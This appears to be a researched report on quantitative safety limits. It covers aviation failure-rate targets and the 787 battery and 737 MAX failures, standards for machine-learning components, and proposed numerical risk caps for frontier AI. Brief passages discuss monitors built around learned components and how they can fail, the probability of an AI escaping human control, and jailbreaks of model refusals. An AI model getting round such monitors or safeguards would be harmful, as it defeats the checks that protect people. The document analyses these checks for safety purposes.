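| True rate per hour | Expected events in 10^8 hours | Chance of no events |
|---|---|---|
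| 10^-9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 × 10^-9 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10^-8 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 × 10^-8 | 3 | 5% |
| 10^-7 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

A failure condition that occurred at ten times the limit would still have more than a one in three chance of never appearing in the record. The last row shows the old limit for all conditions combined, which one aircraft type's record can easily test.

Even pooling every aircraft type doesn't provide quite enough flying hours to show that the limit is met. Boeing puts the total flying time of the world's commercial jets since 1959 at 1,969 million hours. If a failure condition had been possible on all of them and had never happened, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 × 10^-9 per hour, still above the limit.

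An event is more informative than a period without one. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 10^8 hours, so one event would cast doubt on the estimate but not be enough to reject it. The chance of two or more is about 1 in 200, so after two events few people would still believe the estimate.

### The 787 battery

Boeing estimated that a cell in the 787's lithium-ion batteries would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model vented on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. By then, the 787s in service had flown a total of less than 52,000 hours.

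At the predicted rate, 0.005 events would be expected in that time, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but it was very probably at least 70 times the prediction.

The prediction came from the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. If each of those cells had run for two years, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 10^-7 per hour for a battery of eight, but only if the new use resembled the old one. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the cells' workload and surroundings in an aircraft with those in industrial use. Altitude changes in flight, for instance, put stresses on the 787's cells that the industrial cells were not exposed to. At the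 factory, investigators also found that the manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and debris inside cells, and that inspections could not reliably detect them.

A second assumption was that a short circuit inside a cell would release smoke from that cell but not spread to others. Boeing classed venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. It believed only overcharging could start a fire, so it required protection that would make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event.

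The evidence for this was a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a pre-production battery and the neighbouring cells did not vent. The battery was cooler than its maximum operating temperature, and GS Yuasa had not grounded it as Boeing would on the aircraft. After the two incidents, Japanese investigators repeated the nail test on three batteries. The overheating spread to other cells in the two grounded batteries, as it had to all eight cells of the Boston battery, but stayed in one cell in the ungrounded battery.

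The fault tree therefore left out one way a fire could start. Reducing the chance of overcharging to 10^-9 could not prevent a fire that began with a short circuit. Boeing's representatives and FAA engineers had missed the problem in several reviews.

The FAA grounded the American 787s until Boeing had modified the batteries. The changes included a steel enclosure and a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. They were meant to keep the aircraft safe even if a whole battery overheated, so its safety depended less on an accurate estimate of the cells' failure rate.

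### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when its angle to the airflow was too high. A high reading from only one of the two sensors that measure this angle was enough to activate MCAS.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The standards allow a major failure condition to occur at a rate of up to about 10^-5 per flight hour, 10,000 times the catastrophic limit, and allow a single failure to cause it.

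The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, pull the nose up, correct the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure for disconnecting the stabiliser's motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing checked them with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In a real flight, a false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore have several problems to identify at once, some of them suggesting the wrong cause, instead of the single problem the test pilots had.

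On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so. The crew countered all but the last few movements with the switches on the control wheel, but did not disconnect the motor. A different crew had faced the same malfunction on the aircraft's previous flight. They disconnected the motor, reconnected it, disconnected it again when the problem returned, and landed safely.

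The second crash killed all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. This crew apparently did disconnect the motor, but the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that they later reconnected the motor. MCAS then activated again.

Boeing chose the severity class based on a wrong assumption about how people would behave, before anybody calculated a probability, so a more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have helped. If Boeing had classed the malfunction as catastrophic, the design would have been unacceptable at any failure rate, because one faulty sensor could cause the malfunction.

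Training could have made the assumption more realistic. In August 2016 the FAA decided, as Boeing had pushed it to, that pilots of the previous 737 needed no simulator training for the MAX. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that the officials who assessed training did not know that Boeing had given MCAS much more control over the aircraft that March. In 2014, during a discussion of pilot checklists, a Boeing employee had warned that a technique for adjusting the stabiliser was no longer very intuitive for younger pilots. The 737's chief technical pilot replied, "Probably true", but said Boeing had little choice because its goal was to avoid simulator training.

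### Forecasting the next crash

Regulators supplement the estimate made before certification with reports from aircraft in service. US airlines must report certain failures to the FAA, including fires and engine shutdowns in flight, and manufacturers must report dangerous defects they learn about. If a problem looks serious, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or operate aircraft in a particular way.

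The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology to decide whether a directive is needed and how urgent it is. Analysts start from a failure that has already occurred. They estimate how often it will recur, how likely it is to cause an accident and how many hours the fleet will fly, then multiply these to predict the number of accidents if nobody fixes the problem. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how the FAA uses the results in decisions about unsafe conditions and how to correct them.

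The FAA issued an emergency directive on the 737 MAX on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. In a risk analysis completed that December, it predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if MCAS was left unchanged. A congressional committee released the analysis a year later (FlightGlobal). The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). It also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019).

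If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 60,000 hours, 15 accidents would be a rate of about 5 × 10^-8 per flight hour, fifty times the limit for a catastrophic condition. If crews failed to handle one malfunction in a hundred, the malfunction itself would occur at 5 × 10^-6 per hour. That is within the limit for a "major" condition, so the malfunction could meet the requirement Boeing had worked to and still destroy aircraft far more often than the catastrophic limit allows.

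The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the forecast as one crash every two or three years. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft at once. The agency had believed the directive was enough for the time being, according to Aerospace America.

The second crash came four months after the directive. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 20 years, the forecast equals one crash per 6,400 years of aircraft service. About 400 were flying by March 2019. At that rate, a fleet of that size would average one crash every 16 years, so the chance of a crash within four months was about 2 per cent.

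The weakest input was again the pilots' response. Crews lost the aircraft on two of the three flights known from the accident reports. If only one crew in a hundred failed to cope, the chance of losing at least two aircraft out of three would be about one in 3,400. Crews may have handled other cases that investigators never heard about, and only the Ethiopian crew had the directive. But that crew carried out an important part of the procedure and still lost the aircraft.

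After the second crash, the FAA went further and grounded the aircraft by emergency order (*737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary*, 2021). The National Academies later reviewed the risk method and made 13 recommendations, though the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers. The panel suggested, among other things, that data from certification safety assessments could be useful in the method. On instructions from Congress, the FAA's 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

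### Engine shutdowns over the ocean

Some failures that could lead to a catastrophe are common enough to measure. A twin-engined airliner crossing an ocean may lose an engine three hours from the nearest airport and have to fly there on the other. US rules therefore tie approval for such routes to how often the engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. The limit is about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for diversions of up to two hours, 0.02 for up to three hours and 0.01 for longer ones.

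A fleet of 500 twin-engined aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates four million engine hours annually. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, it would have about 80 shutdowns a year. If the rate doubled to about 160 a year, the regulator could tell within months. No aircraft type can provide comparable evidence about a failure condition at 10^-9 per hour.

The chance that both engines stop has to be calculated from the measured rate. At 2 × 10^-5 per engine hour, one of the two engines stops at a rate of 4 × 10^-5 per flight hour, and the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 × 10^-5. If the engines fail independently, multiplying these gives 2.4 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which is close to the catastrophic limit. But one maintenance mistake can affect every engine, as the missing oil seals on all three engines of Eastern Flight 855 show.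 US rules for long overwater flights therefore restrict servicing the same system on both engines during one maintenance visit.

The calculation still depends on independence, but the evidence behind it is much stronger than Boeing's was for the 787 battery, because neither the battery's failure rate nor the consequences of a failure had been tested in airline service.

### Did the calculations make airliners safe?

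Tests and models always differ from real service in some ways, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. In the book *Rational Accidents*, John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that even very good judgement could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours in advance. Some accidents will happen because a reasonable, well-tested belief turns out to be false. Downer calls these rational accidents, since they can occur without anyone being careless.

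Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable, and Downer attributes this to their history. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and keep features that have worked. Thousands of similar aircraft fly millions of hours, which exposes faults that no test revealed. Investigators then work out what went wrong, and the industry corrects it. On this view, engineers rely mainly on a modern airliner's similarity to earlier ones, whose faults have already been found, to know that it is safe.

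The FAA, by contrast, defends its approach, including the numerical values, on the grounds that safety in service has been acceptable. The record supports its claim that airliners are safe enough, but is only weak evidence for the numerical values. If system failures caused a tenth of severe accidents in the 1960s, eliminating them all would have lowered the overall rate only from 10^-6 to 9 × 10^-7 per hour. The rate has fallen to about 5 × 10^-8, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement must have come from reducing other kinds of accident. System failures have also become about ten times rarer, but the numerical limits came in alongside better components, more duplication and decades of corrections after accidents, so it is hard to tell how much the limits contributed.

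Successive versions of the 737 fit Downer's account fairly well. Boeing's figures for crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed people are 0.87 per million flights for the original models, 0.27 for the second generation and 0.08 for the third. The MAX is back at 0.27. Much of the earlier improvement must have come from better training, navigation and warning equipment, which also made other types safer. The MAX has had only two such crashes, and the third generation's rate would give about a one in eight chance of two or more over as many flights. The cause of the crashes is stronger evidence for Downer's account than their number, because both involved a function that the previous generation did not have, just as the 787's fires involved a battery technology new to large airliners.

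However, new designs have not generally started with poor records. Boeing lists no fatal losses for the Airbus A380 or A220, although the A380 fleet is small. If safety came only from long experience with a particular type, we would expect more early accidents. Downer can reply that a new type inherits its engines, flight controls and safety practices from older ones. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost every airliner resembles its predecessors in some way.

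Calculation and experience also depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. Failure rates in a fault tree usually come from service records, and drawing the tree helps engineers find combinations of failures before they cause an accident. On the 787 and the MAX, the method gave wrong answers where engineers had the least relevant experience. Downer applies the same reasoning to nuclear reactors, which are far fewer and more varied than airliners. Reactor designers may use similar calculations, but they cannot cite the airliners' record as evidence that the results are right.

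## How do aviation and industrial standards treat machine-learning components?

None of the main standards or proposals sets a failure probability for a machine-learning component. Aviation bodies control how rigorously companies develop these components, as they do for ordinary software, and so far exclude them from the two most critical assurance levels. Industrial standards apply their numerical targets to the hardware that runs the component and to the conventional equipment around it. Several of these documents were still drafts in December 2026.

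### Why ordinary software rules do not fit

A programmer writes ordinary software to meet requirements, and a reviewer can trace each line back to a requirement. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret these weights, so it is hard to trace a requirement to any part of the network.

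The requirement that tests run every statement in a program is also useless for neural networks. Every neuron plays some part in processing every input, so a single test image can achieve 100 per cent coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

After training, a network normally gives the same answer to the same image. Its mistakes are therefore systematic failures, but developers expect some of them. A network that gives wrong answers to one input in 1,000 might meet its specification, whereas the developers of an ordinary program with the same error rate would look for the bug.

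### Aviation sets a level of rigour and a ceiling

In March 2024 EASA published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). It extends development assurance to the training process, which it calls "learning assurance". A developer must show that the data are correctly labelled and represent the conditions of use, and must test the network on separate data. The developer must also establish an upper limit, called a generalisation bound, on how much worse the network could perform on new data, and check that small changes to the input do not cause large changes in the output.

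Under this guidance, EASA initially accepts only networks trained before they enter service, on examples labelled with the right answer. It accepts none at assurance levels A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer can't get a lower level just by making the network a small part of a larger system.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it includes unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), EASA had not yet published its responses that September,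 and a second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also issued draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

The FAA decides case by case how to assess machine-learning components. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, how to show compliance for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation. It is only level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins had to describe the network's operating conditions, training data and test results.

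Both agencies are helping to draft a common standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first edition covers only networks that the hazard assessment places at level C or below, that learn from labelled examples, and that do not change in service, according to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026 to a target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

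The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process when it should evaluate the finished network. It wants companies to measure the network's expected error, state their confidence in that measurement and show how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The objection is a good one because nobody knows what failure rate a given development process delivers, as Littlewood and Strigini complained about IEC 61508. But a measured error rate depends on the conditions under which it was measured.

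### Industry sorts the technology into classes

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 has three classes of AI technology. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition, defines them by how well existing methods can assure the component:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
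- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- **Class III:** no known methods are sufficient.

One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

The report also grades how the technology is used, from A1, where it makes decisions inside a safety system, to D, where engineers have isolated it from every safety function so that it has no effect on safety. For class III, the report has no adequate set of requirements for any use except D, not even for indirect uses such as a learned controller whose mistakes make a conventional safety system act more often. Learning must also stop before the equipment enters service, except at level D.

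Whether a company may use a network for safety depends on whether the network is class II or class III. Classifying it takes judgement, because a network is class II if somebody can find good enough methods of assuring it, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. It covers class I software, but covers class II only together with the additional requirements in a new specification, TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a safety integrity level (SIL). A computer could therefore meet SIL 3, with fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, while running a network that misreads one image in 1,000, because the SIL would apply only to the computer.

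TS 22440 will set requirements for the subject covered by the technical report. Its scope includes using conventional equipment to keep an AI system safe, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period on the third part of TS 22440, a set of examples, closed in April 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers "output insufficiencies", where a component's output is not good enough even though nothing has broken. Developers choose performance measures and set thresholds for them instead of working to a common failure probability. They must then build an argument that the vehicle is safe, which BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) illustrates with an object-detection network.

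### From errors per image to errors per landing

EASA's 2024 guidance includes the example of a camera system that helps pilots land, developed with the company Daedalean. Suppose a similar system takes ten images a second during the last minute of an approach, or 600 per landing, and its network gets the runway's position wrong in one image in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The display smooths out brief errors, so it misleads the pilot only if five images in a row are wrong.

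If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row starting at any given image would be (10^-3)^5 = 10^-15, or about 6 × 10^-13 per landing. But successive images show almost the same scene. If glare on a wet runway causes an error in one image, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later.

Suppose that after a wrong image, the next is also wrong nine times out of ten. Runs of errors then last ten images on average. Since one image in 1,000 is wrong, a run starts about once in 10,000 images, or 0.06 times per landing. About 66 per cent of runs (0.9^4) last at least five images, so the display misleads the pilot on about 4 per cent of landings.

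| After one wrong image, chance that the next is wrong | Chance of misleading the pilot, per landing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 6 × 10^-13 |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 50 |
| 9 in 10 | about 1 in 25 |
| Certain, for the whole landing | 1 in 1,000 |

The error rate per image is the same in every row, but the rates per landing differ by a factor of more than ten billion. The last row is better than the two above it because its errors all occur in a few landings. An engineer who knows only the average error per image can't tell which row applies.

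Because the danger exists only during landing, the FAA would treat the probability per landing as a probability per flight hour. If a misleading display counted as a "major" failure condition, which has a limit of about 10^-5 per flight hour, a rate of 1 in 25 would be about 4,000 times the limit.

Correlation also reduces the value of the test data. Suppose engineers improve the system until it completes 2,000 test landings without a misleading output. It has processed 1.2 million images, but images from the same landing are correlated, so the 3/n rule has to use the number of landings. This gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10^-3 per landing. Lowering the bound to 10^-5 would take 300,000 such landings. These calculations also assume that the landings are independent and typical, which would not be true of 2,000 summer landings at the same few airports.

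### When conditions shift

An average error rate depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the network. Suppose the original network misreads one image in 10,000 in normal light but 9 per cent of images when the sun is low. If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of the test images, the average is:

(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.09) ≈ 0.001

An airline that often lands towards the setting sun might meet low sun on 20 per cent of its approaches. Its average would then be about 0.018, 18 times higher, even though the network is the same.

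Engineers can correct for this if they know the error rate in each condition and how often the airline will meet it, but not if a condition was missing from the test data, such as a new type of runway lighting. If one landing in 1,000 involved such a condition and the network always failed in it, that alone would add 10^-3 to the error rate per landing, a hundred times the limit for a major failure condition. Generalisation bounds don't usually help, because the standard ones assume that new data come from the same mix of conditions as the old.

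Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery went wrong in a similar way, because its supplier relied on data from cells in industrial use. The problem is worse for a neural network, because engineers understand how heat or vibration damages a battery cell much better than they understand which image features will cause a network to make errors.

Regulators therefore require developers to state a network's operating limits, often called its operational design domain. For the landing system, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and paved runways with standard markings. The FAA wants data covering the whole domain and treats what the network does outside it as unintended behaviour. EASA also advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect "data drift", a gradual change in the inputs after the system enters service. Developers can set limits that exclude low sun once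 they know it causes errors, but they cannot do the same for conditions they have not thought of.

### A conventional monitor and backup

The usual solution is to surround the learned component with conventional equipment and base the numerical claim on that equipment. A monitor checks the component's output against fixed limits and, if the output is outside them, blocks it or switches to a simpler backup. TR 5469 covers both designs. Engineers can assess the monitor by standard methods because nothing in it is learned.

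A monitor for the landing system could compare the network's runway position with one calculated from satellite navigation and a stored map. If the two disagreed by more than a set distance, the monitor would blank the display, and the pilot would land by other means or go around. If the network gave a misleading position on one landing in 25, the monitor could miss at most one in 4,000 of those errors for the system to meet the target of 10^-5 per landing. Showing that the monitor meets this limit would take about 12,000 simulated errors without a miss, which is far easier than flying 300,000 landings.

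The network's error rate still matters, because it determines how often the monitor has to act. In the earlier tank example, the pressure became dangerous once in ten years and the safety function had to meet SIL 3. If the owner installed a learned controller that let this happen once a year, the same function would need a probability of failure on demand of 2 × 10^-5, which falls in SIL 4.

An owner who does not know how often the controller will go wrong could assume that it always does. The owner would then need no evidence about the controller, but the safety function would have to meet the whole target by itself, at about 2 × 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour. That is close to the strictest figure that IEC 61508 allows for one system.

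The monitor must also not make the same mistakes as the network. If engineers trained the network using the same map that the monitor relies on, and the map shows a runway in the wrong place, the monitor will not flag the network's wrong position. Tests with simulated errors would not reveal this problem unless they included a faulty map.

Monitors work best where engineers can write the safe limits as a simple rule, such as a maximum pressure or speed. They are harder to design for tasks like recognising a person on a runway, where checking the answer takes much the same ability as producing it. In the landing example, satellite navigation is a good check on the camera, but the monitor can't work when satellite signals are jammed, which is when a pilot needs the camera most.

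The system must also have a safe fallback for when the monitor rejects the output. If the display goes blank, a pilot can abort the landing and go around. On an aircraft with no pilot, the backup has to land the aircraft itself, and that ability needs its own evidence.

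## What numerical limits have been proposed for frontier AI, and has anyone adopted one?

The best-known proposal would cap the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in 100 million per year. Other figures in the debate come from physics and range from three in a million down to one in a million billion. Reviewers who examined the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025 found no such limit in any of them. Some companies and California's legislature have put numbers on how much harm would count as catastrophic, but they describe its likelihood only in words.

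### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, testified on 2 December 2025 that the risk from AI that people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the transcript of this pre-trial testimony, given for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Russell compared the figure with background dangers such as asteroids. An impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs happens very roughly once in 100 million years, so AI at this limit would about double that danger.

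Russell has also based a limit for extinction risk from AI on the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown, though the reported figures vary. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he took one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown and concluded that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a version of the argument that uses one in a million per year for a meltdown and one in 100 million for extinction.

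The step from meltdown to extinction is the weakest part of the nuclear argument. Suppose a meltdown would kill 10,000 people. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, so keeping expected deaths the same would mean lowering a limit of 10^-7 per year to about 10^-13. Russell lowers it only to 10^-8 or 10^-9. The asteroid argument avoids this problem because it doesn't scale up from a smaller accident. But people put up with asteroids mainly because they have had no choice, which is a poor reason to accept an equal risk that companies create.

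Russell told the interviewer that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article lists estimates from technology executives of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 10 per cent chance is ten million times the limit of one in 100 million, but the 10 per cent is a total and the limit is a yearly rate. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent risk is about a million times the limit, and over a century it is about 100,000 times the limit, which matches Russell's range.

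Under Russell's proposal, a developer would have to show before deploying a system that the risk of losing control of it was below the limit. Russell has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, so extinction would be one of several outcomes with a limit.

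### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later discussed this with the writer Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton reportedly would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

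Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced this figure. In their report, the physicists argued from established physics that such a reaction was not reasonable to expect, but they gave no probability. In 2000 Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably regarded three in a million as about the highest risk anyone should accept, even in a world war.

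In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew on this story to propose that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. A Guardian article, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives Compton's odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of the figure in Kent's account. Tegmark wants several companies to agree on the calculation, so that the result creates political pressure for safety measures. He estimates a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat to humanity, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, so someone would still have to choose a limit to compare it with.

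Kent argues for a much stricter limit, in response to a safety claim about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this was below 2 × 10^-8 over the collider's ten-year life, and presented the result as proof of safety. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people then alive, this bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He argues that the risk should be no more than about 10^-15 per year to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards, even without counting future generations.

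At its bound, the collider would have met Russell's limit, since 2 × 10^-8 over ten years is 2 × 10^-9 per year. It would have exceeded Kent's by a factor of two million. (The actual risk may have been far below the bound, and a second group of physicists considered the theoretical arguments alone sufficient to rule out a catastrophe.)

### How to choose a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how companies and regulators should set a limit but does not propose a figure. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold could cap how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

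They found that regulators in other industries set risk limits in three main ways: by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common, and it works reasonably well for the risk to one person, where many regulators have settled on a one in a million chance of death per year. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year.

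Scaling these limits down in proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit for extinction of between about 10^-13 and 10^-18 per year. Kent's figure is within this range, and Russell's is at least 80,000 times looser. A supporter of a looser limit would have to argue that AI's benefits justify it. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a higher limit, and they think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits. They also warn that company revenue, which maritime regulators use to estimate benefits, would leave out many of the benefits of AI, such as scientific advances.

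For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company adds safeguards. The company would choose a tolerable level of risk, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that level. It could then test whether a model has that capability. The researchers don't want risk estimates alone to settle the decision, because the estimates are still unreliable.

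### Per year, per company or per model

The table compares the limits by multiplying each one by a world population of eight billion.

| Limit | Unit | Basis | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, 3 × 10^-6 | Once, for the bomb tests | Unknown | 24,000 |
| Russell, 10^-8 | Per year | Asteroids or nuclear power | 80 a year |
| Russell's stricter figure, 10^-9 | Per year | Nuclear power | 8 a year |
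| Kent, 10^-15 | Per year | Radiation policy | 1 in 125,000 years |

For any one person, Russell's limit is a hundred times stricter than the usual limit of one in a million per year. It looks lax only when we consider how many people would die at once.

Compton's limit applied to a single decision, while Russell's applies every year. A single risk of three in a million equals 300 years of Russell's allowance. A yearly limit suits a danger that continues for as long as people use AI. It is easy to misuse for a one-off danger, such as switching on a new kind of system for the first time, because a developer could appear to comply by averaging the risk over several centuries. Similarly, when a fault matters only at landing, the FAA does not let manufacturers average its risk over a long flight.

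Russell's limit is for the whole world. If ten companies each ran a risk of 10^-8 per year, the total would be 10^-7 per year. If each company released five models a year and applied the limit to every model separately, the models released in one year would carry a total risk of 5 × 10^-7 per year, fifty times his limit.

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has proposed that outside assessors estimate the risk from each AI company and that the government cap it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the group's worked example, in which three companies race to build much more capable systems. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent with the cap. These figures are judgements made for illustration, and the 40 per cent is the scheme's expected result, not a level the group considers acceptable. But they show why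 a limit needs to specify whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. If the three companies contribute equally, a total of 40 per cent means about 16 per cent for each, while allowing each company 40 per cent would allow a total of 78 per cent.

Many companies count only "marginal risk", the amount a model adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues consider this sensible for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that companies use different baselines. If the baseline includes models that competitors have already released, it rises with every release. If twenty companies each release a model that adds a risk of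 one in 10,000, together they add a risk of one in 500.

### What companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capability instead of estimated risk, and most did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 resulting frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

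No framework stated how much risk the company would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Several came close on severity:

- **OpenAI** counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It was unclear what probability of this the company would accept.
- **xAI** set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It set none for loss of control.
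- **Meta** described catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud.
- **Google DeepMind** referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. For misaligned models, it set no criteria for acceptable risk because it regarded its thresholds as exploratory.

OpenAI gave a numerical threshold for one capability, AI self-improvement. The threshold was progress equal to one model generation in a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company can measure this, but it does not indicate how likely a catastrophe would be once a model reaches the threshold.

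The frameworks also set no measurable requirements for safeguards, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. No company described how it had decided what level of risk to accept.

The scores depend on the reviewers' choice of criteria, which they took from a proposal by a group that included one of the reviewers, Siméon Campos. The reviewers assessed only the published frameworks, so a company with a numerical limit in an internal document would have received no credit for it. Neither point affects the finding that the published frameworks contained no such limit.

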